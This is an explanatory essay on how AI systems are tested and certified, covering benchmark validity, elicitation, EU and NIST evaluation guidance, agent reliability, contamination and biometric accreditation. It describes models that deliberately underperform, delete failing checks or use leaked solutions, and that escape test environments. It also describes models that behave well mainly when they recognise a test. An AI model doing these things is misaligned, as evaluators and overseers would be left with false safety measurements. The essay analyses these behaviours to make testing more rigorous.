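A melanoma app has one purpose, so a tester can say which lesions belong to its application domain and draw some at random, but a general-purpose language model has no such domain. An insurer may use it to answer customers, a school to mark essays and a bank to write software, and its developer doesn't know about most of these uses when it releases the model. The model also has no single accuracy, because accuracy depends on the mix of questions it is asked. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of travel questions and 60 percent of tax questions correctly (invented figures). It would be right 91.5 percent of the time at a travel agency where one question in ten is about tax and the rest are about travel, but only 67 percent of the time at an accountant's office where eight in ten are about tax.

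Testers therefore rely on benchmarks and treat the score as a sign of some ability, such as reasoning or programming. This raises the problem of construct validity, familiar from psychology, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The problem arises because reasoning cannot be checked independently of such tests, the way a biopsy can check a cancer diagnosis.

The score also depends on how the tester sets up the model. The wording of the prompt matters, and so do the tools the model can use and the computing budget. An agent has a scaffold as well, which is the software that calls the model again and again, passes on its commands and returns the results. Suppose an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its attempts, and the tester counts the task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success is

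1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 30 percent, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 97 percent. The same agent can therefore score 30 or 97 percent on the same task, depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

Often the best solution is to test the product instead of the model. Once the insurer has built its chatbot, the tester again has an application domain to sample from: the questions customers ask. NIST has moved in this direction with AI 200-2, a draft framework that organisations use to build their own evaluations in four stages. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. But some claims are about the model itself, whichever product it is part of, such as whether it could help somebody attack a power grid.

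### Three criteria in the EU's code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers claims of that kind. It offers a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's obligations for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An unofficial online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon capture hundreds of models.

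The Code uses risk scenarios in place of an application domain. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour" in the evaluations and lists three criteria: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity, in its usual scientific sense, means that the score reflects what the model did on the tasks and not a fault in the test, such as a bug or a leaked answer.

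Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed these three and a fourth, portability, for the EU when no standards for such evaluations existed. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices that may promote the three, borrowing from fields such as psychology, economics and biology.

In most of these evaluations, a high score counts against the developer. Unlike the maker of the melanoma app, a developer that wants to show that its model is no use to attackers benefits if the test finds little, and a poor prompt or a small budget is enough to achieve that. The Code therefore sets requirements for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Developers must use techniques that are at least state of the art, minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), and match the elicitation skills of the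 attackers in the scenario. Where appropriate, evaluators get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also get the time and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

These rules apply to the full assessment before release. Between full assessments, developers can run lighter evaluations that need not follow Appendix 3. A developer can also skip the independent external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on all relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If two models are equally capable, the new one will still score higher on about half the benchmarks by chance. With five benchmarks and independent results,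 it has only a 3 percent chance of scoring higher on none. Whether it meets the condition will therefore often depend on how much error is allowed. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which makes the condition harder to meet. Appendix 2 doesn't give a number for either margin.

### From the American draft to an international procedure

NIST's document on benchmarks, AI 800-2, is still a draft as far as the public record shows. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it was released on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which practices are established and which are only emerging, so it did not regard all of them as settled.

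The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). The full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul (AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. An evaluator hired by the insurer to choose between two models for its chatbot would apply it as follows.

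The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test before developing or running it. Comparing two models requires different benchmarks and scoring than assessing the risk of misuse.

The evaluator next defines the construct, which is the exact ability to be measured, and states what it leaves out. For example, answering customers' questions involves finding the right clause, applying it to the case and calculating the payment. The evaluator should score these parts separately, because otherwise a model that is poor at arithmetic may appear unable to read a contract.

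**Benchmark.** The evaluator surveys the published benchmarks and reads some of their questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator records whether it measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome that matters. A bar exam would only be related to the insurer's construct. If both models score close to 100 percent, the benchmark is saturated and cannot show which is better. The evaluator also checks the number and variety of questions and the risk of contamination.

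The **protocol** is the full set of test instructions: which questions to use, how to format the prompts, how to query the models and how to score the answers. It should allow fair comparison, resemble real use and stay within budget.

**Elicitation.** The evaluator tries out prompts and settings and records each change, the reason for it and its effect. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of words is. Even at zero, the answers are not fully repeatable, because the provider's servers process requests in varying batches. Two providers may also serve versions of the same model that differ in ability, for instance because one stores the parameters less precisely to save money. The evaluator therefore records the provider, as well as the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on.

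The evaluator does small trial runs before the full run. The evaluator keeps complete logs of inputs, outputs and grading, and labels the logs so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final result.

**Debugging.** While the test runs, the evaluator reads transcripts to look for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and unintended refusals. Models can also exploit loopholes, for example by searching for the answers online, deleting a failing check or finding a solution file left in the test environment. If a score differs substantially from published scores, the evaluator should find out why, since the provider may be serving a degraded version of the model.

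The Network's advice to debug by reading failed runs and anomalous outputs in particular risks biasing the results. An evaluator who examines only failures will mostly find errors that lowered the model's score. Correcting these raises the score, while successful cheating goes unnoticed. A random sample of the successes needs the same scrutiny. Checking results against the developer's published figures has a similar effect, because an independent evaluator will look hardest for mistakes when the two disagree.

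The guidance does not set pass marks or explain how to build a benchmark or interpret the results, although the statistical report by Keller and colleagues partly covers interpretation. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist judgement, measurements of how a model tends to behave, open-world evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) covers uplift studies and is open for comment until 22 February. A developer needs many of the excluded methods to assess the risks in the EU code. An evaluator of cyberattack risk, for example, would want to test agents and attack the safeguards, so a developer cannot satisfy Appendix 3 by following the Network's procedure alone.

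### The same prompt for every model, or the best for each

The insurer's evaluator has to decide whether to give both models the same prompt. According to the Network, this depends on the purpose of the test. The invented results below show how much the choice can matter.

| Model (invented) | Correct answers with a common prompt | Correct answers with the best prompt found for that model |
|---|---|---|
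| X | 82% | 84% |
| Y | 74% | 89% |

X leads by 8 points in one column and trails by 5 in the other. Both results can be correct because they support different claims.

| Prompt used in the test | Claim it supports | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both models | With this prompt, X answers more questions correctly than Y | A company that can replace the model in its software but not the prompt |
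| The best found for each, with equal effort | With skilled prompting, Y can reach about 89% | A buyer with its own engineers, or an assessor of misuse |
| The one in the finished product | Customers will get this share of correct answers | A conformity assessor |

Whoever wrote the common prompt probably tried it out on a particular model, so it may favour related models. Results with the best prompt depend on how hard the evaluator searched for it. If the evaluator worked for a week on the prompt for Y and an hour on the one for X, the second column compares the evaluator's efforts as much as the models. Even a long search gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a better prompt may exist. This hardly matters to a buyer such as the insurer, which can use the prompt the evaluator found, but it matters a lot for a claim that a model *cannot* help with a cyberattack, because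 an attacker may search longer.

Searching for a prompt also inflates the score if the evaluator uses the same questions to choose the prompt and to report the result. The best prompt can score well partly by luck, just like the best of 20 versions of the melanoma app. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 80 percent and their errors are independent, the best will on average score about 85 percent on a 200-question test.

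The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three separate sets, with a handful for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result.

That split can leave too few questions in the final test to decide between two models. If the insurer has 1,000 questions and keeps 250 for the final test, model Y's 5-point lead has a standard error of about 3 points and could easily be chance. With 200 questions for tuning and 800 for the final test, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the lead is convincing. The Network allows for this in a footnote, where it calls the percentages a rule of thumb and explains that the absolute size of the tuning set is what usually matters. A conformity assessor who tests a finished product with a fixed prompt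 has nothing to tune and can use nearly all the questions for the final test.

### How good the published benchmarks are

The procedure assumes that a suitable benchmark exists. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see whether they measure what their makers say. About half were aimed at abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A poorly described test may still be sound, since conference papers are often short, but a conformity assessor can rely only on what the makers documented. For many of these benchmarks, that is too little to connect a score with a requirement.

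Benchmarks for agents have additional faults, because the grader has to work out from the state of a computer or database whether the agent did its job. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist, mainly for checking that only an agent with the ability being tested can solve the task and that a positive score means the agent solved it.

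Well-known benchmarks failed on the second question. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software, used too few checks to catch some wrong repairs. τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, counted some empty responses as successes. When a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Such faults can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms, for example by giving a score of 40 where 20 would be right. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of cyberattack skills, and reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percent.

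The two studies identify problems that need different remedies. Missing checks and overly lenient grading are engineering faults that a laboratory can find by running a dummy agent or reading transcripts, but debugging will not establish what "harmlessness" means.

### Agents that succeed some of the time

Even a sound benchmark can hide how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They described the study to NIST in a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent by researchers at Princeton University. It uses twelve metrics in four groups, adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

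- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when the tester repeats the task.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

Consistency matters because agents with the same success rate can behave differently. For example, of two hypothetical agents with a 70 percent success rate, agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while agent B has a 70 percent chance of solving each task.

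| Rule for counting a task as solved, in five runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the runs | 70 | 70 |
| At least one success | 70 | almost 100 |
| A majority of successes | 70 | 84 |
| Five successes | 70 | 17 |

A company can work with agent A by giving the 30 difficult tasks to people. It cannot do this with agent B, because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will fail. B may still be the better choice where answers are easy to check, as in a search for a bug, since it nearly always succeeds after repeated attempts. The rule for combining attempts is therefore part of the claim, and the tester has to set it in advance.

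Across the study's models, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with a crashed service but failed when somebody reworded a request. Most could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would get wrong. The researchers call their findings preliminary, since they used only a few benchmarks, and agents have changed a good deal since late 2025. The study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable agents are today.

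The Princeton comment slightly overstates the case by describing reliability as independent of capability. An agent that solves every task every time is perfectly consistent, so consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100 percent. An agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, so neither figure means much without the other.

The researchers also found that mistakes in the answer key distort measurements of predictability more than they distort accuracy. A hypothetical agent that reports 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time would score about 81 percent if a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, and would wrongly appear overconfident by 9 points. When the researchers used only τ-bench tasks with verified answers, predictability improved for almost all agents.

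### Objections to the American draft

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective in AI 800-2. The draft presents the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers consider repeated runs a basic requirement. They also want testers to vary the wording and conditions systematically and to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. The draft lists publishing transcripts as an emerging practice, while they see it as necessary for judging whether an agent is safe. On τ-bench, only the transcripts, not the final scores, showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in all models.

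One useful suggestion for conformity assessment is to state whether the agent will work alone. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist an employee who checks every result, but not to pay out insurance claims unsupervised.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society organisations argue that an evaluator can follow the draft faithfully and still miss discrimination, because it contains no instruction to look for it. The NFHA had applied the draft when testing whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, in defining what to measure. Manual checks also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

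The groups want evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and employment to cover two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that the model gives different answers to identical requests from people of different groups. Disparate impact means that its answers put one group at a disadvantage overall. Disparate treatment is fairly easy to test, even in a general-purpose model. A tester can send the same home-buying request twice, changing only the buyer's race, and compare the recommended homes without knowing which homes would be ideal. Disparate impact is harder to test because it depends on who uses the product and what they ask, so the test needs a specific application domain.

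NFHA also asks NIST to address contamination in this area, arguing that models may do well on existing benchmarks because these don't test for all forms of discrimination. But that is a gap in coverage, which keeping the questions secret would not close.

NIST said from the start that it did not plan to publish the comments, and it does not appear to have answered either letter. In both, the commenters ask NIST to expand its document on how to run a benchmark to cover what to measure. A voluntary guide for technical staff can reasonably leave that choice to its users, but a conformity scheme that adopted the guide would have to specify what to measure.

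### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is harder to prevent for language models than for the melanoma app, because their developers train them on huge quantities of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. If *a* is the model's true success rate on new questions and *c* the share of questions to which it has memorised the answers, then

measured success rate = *a* + *c* × (1 − *a*).

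A model with a true rate of 60 percent that has memorised a quarter of the answers scores 70 percent. The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others. It also doesn't account for training on the *format* of a benchmark, which the Network says raises the score even if every question is new.

A tester can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. If the score drops from 70 percent on the original set to 60 percent on the new one, the model may have memorised answers, or the new questions may be harder. Testing models that existed before the benchmark was published helps to separate the two explanations, because they cannot have been trained on it. If their scores also fall by 10 points, the new questions are probably harder.

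Agents can also obtain the answers during the test by searching the web. Testers can prevent this by switching off internet access or using unpublished questions. Sequestered data, which NIST uses in its AITE programme, protect against both problems only if the model cannot find the data from inside the test environment. This is a practical concern, since the programme started after reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

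Whether contamination makes a verdict too lenient or too cautious depends on the claim being tested. It makes a bad model look good if the claim is that the model answers customers correctly. But if the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill, memorised answers make it look more dangerous than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, the result can be wrong even if the test has fresh questions, a sound grader and enough repetitions. Test tasks often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a request that is too obviously tempting. The Network warns that a model may behave differently in response, and treats this as a threat to external validity because such clues are unlikely to occur in real use. The EU code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of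 systemic risk.

The car industry provides a precedent for products that behave differently when tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured correctly, and repeating the test anywhere in the country would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments into cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

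Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, but a language model could develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, so the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Its test results, like Volkswagen's, would then not show how it behaves in normal use.

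Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1 percent of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 10 percent of all others (invented figures). If it recognises 80 percent of the test tasks, the tester measures a violation rate of 2.8 percent. A newer version recognises 95 percent, and the measured rate drops to about 1.5 percent. The new version appears almost twice as safe, but in real use, where neither version takes its task for a test, both break the rules in 10 percent of tasks.

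If a newer model breaks fewer rules in a test and also mentions more often that it is being tested, it may have become safer, better at recognizing tests, or both. A tester can compare the runs in which the model mentions being tested with those in which it does not. If violations are much rarer in the first group, the overall violation rate probably understates how often the model would break rules in real use. Similar rates in both groups do not show that the overall rate is accurate, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and measuring this unspoken recognition is still an open research problem. The two groups may also differ in other ways. For instance, obviously artificial tasks may also be easier.

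Removing the clues that reveal a test is more promising. The tester can replay tasks from records of real use, with personal details replaced. For an agent, removing clues conflicts with the need for containment. A sandbox without internet access stops the agent from looking up answers or harming outsiders, but it is also a strong clue and removes tools the agent would have at work. The closest equivalent to testing a car on ordinary roads is to check a random sample of the agent's actual work after release and compare the violation rate with the one from the test.

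## Who is qualified to test AI systems

A customer who receives a test report can read the score but usually can't tell whether the laboratory installed the right version of the AI system or degraded the test photographs by compressing them. Only a second test would show this, and few customers can afford one. Accreditation is a cheaper alternative in which an authority with its own experts examines the laboratory and customers rely on that examination.

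### How a laboratory earns accreditation

Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. The Dutch accreditation council, the Raad voor Accreditatie, describes its procedure in *Beleidsregel Accreditaties* (2025). Its assessors first check the laboratory's manuals against the standard. They then visit the laboratory to examine records, interview staff and watch them carry out tests. They may also pick a finished job and review it with the people who did it. The council can choose which activities to examine, so a laboratory cannot show only its best work.

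If the assessors find a fault that could make results unreliable, the laboratory has at most ten working days to respond. It has six weeks for a lesser fault. In both cases it must look for the cause and work out whether the fault affected earlier results. Someone who took no part in the assessment reviews the file, a committee advises, and the council's board decides. An accreditation lasts at most four years, with a new assessment usually every year.

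The certificate's annex, the scope of accreditation, lists only the activities in which the laboratory has shown its competence. For each activity, the laboratory must also show that it has validated the method. A laboratory whose scope covers only face recognition is therefore not accredited to test the melanoma app, even if the same people would test both on the same computers.

If nobody yet holds a Dutch accreditation for a kind of test, the council first has to work out how to assess it, which takes extra time and money. The council normally decides within six months, but it can take another six, for example if it has not yet been able to watch the work in practice. AI laboratories are likely to run into both problems. Few customers will order an accredited test before the law requires one, so the assessors will have little to watch.

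ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to be impartial. A laboratory has to keep checking for pressures that could bias its results, including financial ones, and show how it removes or limits those pressures.

Accreditation bodies sign agreements to accept each other's accreditations so that exporters can use them abroad, and teams of peers from other countries check that each member deserves this recognition. EU law requires such recognition between member states, and a German certificate issued by DAkkS (2025) cites the rule that national authorities must recognise it as equivalent to their own. But mutual recognition concerns laboratories' competence, not their methods, so it doesn't make two laboratories' scores for "robustness" comparable.

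### Several laboratories, one item

An assessor who watches a test can see whether the staff follow the method, but not whether the answer is right. That is the purpose of a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in such comparisons where suitable ones exist. Each laboratory receives a z-score:

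*z* = (*x* − *X*) / σ,

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the value the organiser treats as correct, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable among competent laboratories.

Suppose an organiser sends twelve laboratories the same frozen version of the melanoma app and the same 1,000 photographs of melanomas. In this invented example, the assigned value is a sensitivity of 95.0 percent, and σ is 1.2 percentage points. One laboratory reports 91.6 percent, so its z-score is (91.6 − 95.0) / 1.2, or −2.8. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 3 in either direction requires action, and anything in between is a warning. A competent laboratory would score beyond 2 in either direction by chance about once in twenty rounds. This laboratory should look for a cause, and a good place to start would be how it converts its image files.

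The verdict depends on both numbers the organiser chooses, σ and the assigned value. With a σ of 0.6, the same result would score −5.7. The assigned value matters especially if the organiser simply uses the participants' average. In the trial with NIST's lead paint, the highest result from the 36 laboratories was 271 milligrams per kilogram. If σ is the laboratories' standard deviation of 30, that result scores 1.6 against their average of 222, which is satisfactory, but 2.1 against the certified value of 208.8, which is a warning.

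Software is a better test item than paint in one respect, because every laboratory gets an identical copy. The organiser can also plant a fault in the app and see which laboratories find it. But the laboratories in this example receive the photographs and diagnoses ready-made, so the comparison tests only whether they can run the app and count its answers, not whether they can recruit patients or establish a diagnosis. A proficiency test that covers more of the work is less able to detect a given error. If each laboratory had to find its own 1,000 melanomas, random variation between samples would add about 0.69 points of scatter. The combined standard deviation would be √(1.2² + 0.69²), or 1.38, and the laboratory's z-score would shrink to −2.5.

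For language models, the closest thing to a proficiency test so far is a series of joint exercises by the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. In February 2025, a larger group tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A third exercise, later that year, dealt with agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

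The results of the second exercise differed between languages, partly because the models' safeguards differed and partly because the measurements did. Compared with human reviewers, language-model graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. Some translations needed more cultural context to convey the same request, and the human reviewers needed clearer instructions for labelling answers. Participants in the third exercise focused mainly on such problems of method and treated the models' scores as secondary.

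None of this is a proficiency test, because there was no assigned value to compare the institutes' results with. Different people also reviewed each language, so if Telugu answers got worse marks than French ones, the model may have behaved worse in Telugu or the Telugu reviewers may have been stricter. Having every institute grade the same set of answers in one language would help to separate these explanations.

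### A face login, from protocol to certificate

Accredited testing of machine-learning products is already routine in biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. Suppose a company wants a certificate for software that unlocks a phone when it recognises the owner's face. The results below are invented.

The laboratory first agrees on a protocol with the company, which fixes the software version, the threshold at which two faces count as the same, the lighting, and the number of tries a user gets. ISO/IEC 19795-1 sets the general rules for such performance tests. A draft from Biometric iTC, a group that writes security requirements for biometric products, gives the standard definitions of the errors. The false match rate is the share of strangers' samples that the software wrongly matches to another person's stored template, when the strangers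 are not trying to imitate that person. The false non-match rate is the share of genuine samples that the software fails to match to their owner.

Two further rates, false accept and false reject, apply to the whole transaction rather than to a single comparison. If the phone allows three tries and each has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger gets in about 3 times in 10,000. The extra tries also help the owner, but whatever spoiled the first picture, such as a low sun, will often spoil the next two. A 5 percent failure rate per try would fall to about 1 in 8,000 over three tries only if the tries were independent.

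Next the laboratory recruits volunteers who resemble the phone's future users. It checks their identity documents, partly so that nobody takes part twice. If someone enrolled under two names, the software would correctly recognise them as the same person, but the laboratory would count a false match.

By the rule of 3, the laboratory needs 30,000 independent comparisons without an error to support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. It can get these from 246 volunteers by comparing everyone with everyone else, because *k* volunteers form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, which here is 30,135. A single false match would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,400, and the company would fail the test.

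The rule of 30 is for estimating an error rate rather than showing that it is low. Once a test has produced at least 30 errors, one can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. The number of errors in repeated tests has a standard deviation of roughly its own square root. For 30 errors, that is about 5.5, or 18 percent, and a 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 times as far in each direction, or 30 percent. If the 246 volunteers each try to unlock their own phones five times and 37 of the 1,230 attempts fail, the observed false reject rate is 3.0 percent and the true rate probably lies between 2.1 and 3.9 percent. To estimate a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 equally well, the laboratory would need about 300,000 comparisons, which takes 776 people.

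Both rules assume independent comparisons, but these comparisons aren't independent because each volunteer appears in 245 pairs. Suppose one man has a badly lit template that matches six other people, and nobody else causes an error. The measured rate is 1 in 5,000, but without him it would be zero. The laboratory can allow for this dependence by bootstrapping, as long as it resamples people rather than pairs.

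Iris scanners, fingerprint readers and face recognition all go through tests of this kind, and both private schemes and governments issue certificates. One of the best-known schemes is run by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024) covers two programmes, one for biometric components in devices and one for verifying people's faces remotely. Laboratories accredited by FIDO do the testing, and FIDO issues the certificate. The testing laboratory iBeta, in its *Biometrics ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022), describes the component programme as a mixture of online tests, with people in front of the device, and offline tests, which use the samples collected from them.

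SC Media's *Improved biometric security sought by new FIDO Alliance certification* reports that the face verification programme uses at least 10,000 tests. Even if all of them compared strangers and none produced an error, the rule of 3 would only support a claim that the error rate is at most 3 in 10,000. Readers therefore learn little from the number of tests unless they also know the kind of test and the number of people tested.

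#### Does it work equally well for everyone?

False matches are more common between people who look alike, and strangers of the same sex, age and ethnic background usually look more alike than strangers chosen at random. If the 246 volunteers fall into six equal groups of this kind, only 4,920 of the 30,135 possible pairs, or 16 percent, are within a group. A thief from the owner's group could then have up to six times the average chance of unlocking the phone.

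The laboratory can calculate a rate for each group, but 41 people provide only 820 pairs. Zero errors in 820 comparisons supports an error rate of only about 1 in 270, which is far higher than 1 in 10,000. A fair test needs about 246 people in each group, or almost 1,500 in all.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, standardises how to measure such differences between demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*, the Australian laboratory BixeLab was the first in the world to be accredited for this standard. A NIST programme granted the accreditation, which was due to expire on 30 June 2025 unless renewed. FIDO's 2024 rules make evaluating differences between groups optional, so a FIDO certificate does not by itself show that anyone evaluated them.

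#### Attacks with fakes

A thief can also try to unlock a phone with a photograph or a mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of how well a system detects these presentation attacks. The laboratory makes several types of fake for each of a small group of enrolled people and counts how often the phone unlocks. In 2021 FIDO cut the number of people enrolled for this test from 25 to 15 and raised the number of types of fake at its second level of difficulty from six to eight, according to the revision history in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2021).

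Suppose the laboratory makes ten attempts per person with each type, or 150 attempts per type. Printed photographs never succeed, videos on a tablet succeed 3 times, and silicone masks succeed 24 times. The average success rate is 6 percent, but the rate for masks is 16 percent. A thief will use a mask, so the average understates the risk. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, laboratories therefore report each type separately.

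A perfect result against one type of fake shows little about another, because attackers keep inventing new ones. FIDO added deepfake videos to its attack tests in 2024. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false video straight into the software, so testing it requires a different method.

#### The limits for a certificate

FIDO's limits have changed several times. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) changed the limits to 5 percent for false rejections and 7 percent for successful attacks. The 2021 edition set the limit on successful attacks at 15 percent for the first level of certification and 7 percent for the second. The masks' success rate against the phone would exceed both. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) is a later version, so a buyer comparing two certificates needs to know which edition each one refers to.

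A certificate also depends on the scope of the laboratory's accreditation. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* describes a French example. The national accreditation body, COFRAC, accredited CLR Labs for attack detection on faces and fingerprints, for injection attacks under the European specification CEN/TS 18099, and for face recognition performance under ISO/IEC 19795-1 and 19795-2. CLR Labs presents the accreditation as a help to clients with the AI Act. The listed tests can help by providing evidence about accuracy and resistance to attack, but they do not cover the Act's requirements on human oversight or the quality of training data.

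### Which other systems could be tested this way

Face recognition is unusually easy to test. The software only has to decide whether two samples come from the same person, laboratories have agreed on which error rates to measure, and testers can confirm each volunteer's identity with a passport. The volunteers also provide many comparisons, because each person's sample can be compared with everyone else's. A tester of the melanoma app can't multiply test cases this way and needs a new lesion for each one.

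| Use of AI | Narrow task? | Agreed error rates? | Can the tester check the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading number plates | Yes | Yes, such as the share read wrongly | Yes, by looking at the plate |
| Estimating age from a face | Yes | Largely, such as the average error in years | Yes, from a birth certificate |
| Flagging melanoma | Yes | Yes, sensitivity and specificity | Usually, but a biopsy is costly and sometimes wrong |
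| Recognising emotions | Fairly | Only once people agree on the categories | No document records what somebody felt |
| Ranking job applicants | No, jobs differ | No | Only partly, and only for those the employer hired |
| Answering any question in a chat | No | No | For some questions |

Laboratories could test the systems in the first two rows with many of the methods used for biometrics. They could test the melanoma app in a similar way if someone paid for the diagnoses. The AI Act counts emotion recognition as biometrics, but it lacks the known correct answers that make biometrics testable. A laboratory can know for certain who is in front of its camera but not whether she is afraid. It can ask her or have other people judge her face, but these methods may give different answers.

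### What the newer schemes attest

DEKRA (2026), a German testing and certification company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it to assess three kinds of system under the AI Act: those that identify people at a distance, those that recognise emotions, and those that categorise people by physical traits or behaviour. DEKRA described itself as the first certification body accredited for such systems under the Act. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds.

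These accreditations show that the companies can carry out an assessment, not that any AI system has passed one. An accredited company becomes a notified body only if a member state designates it. In its announcement, DEKRA urged manufacturers to seek certification before August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council have since postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2027.

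DEKRA's announcement also calls the company "the first laboratory accredited under the EU AI Act", which blurs the distinction between laboratories and certifiers. A laboratory measures, while a certifier reviews evidence, including other people's measurements, and decides whether to certify. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the European association of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for assessments under Annex VII because these involve checking the technical documentation as well as auditing the provider's management system. For procedures that consist mainly of such an audit, the association often recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, but adds that the auditors must also know the product.

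Accredited certifiers still need criteria to certify against. Until the European standard on accuracy is finished, DEKRA and BSI have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means for an emotion recognition system. The Dutch accreditation council can check that each has a sound procedure and follows it, but two sound procedures probably won't always lead to the same verdict.

#### An inspection laboratory owned by the supplier

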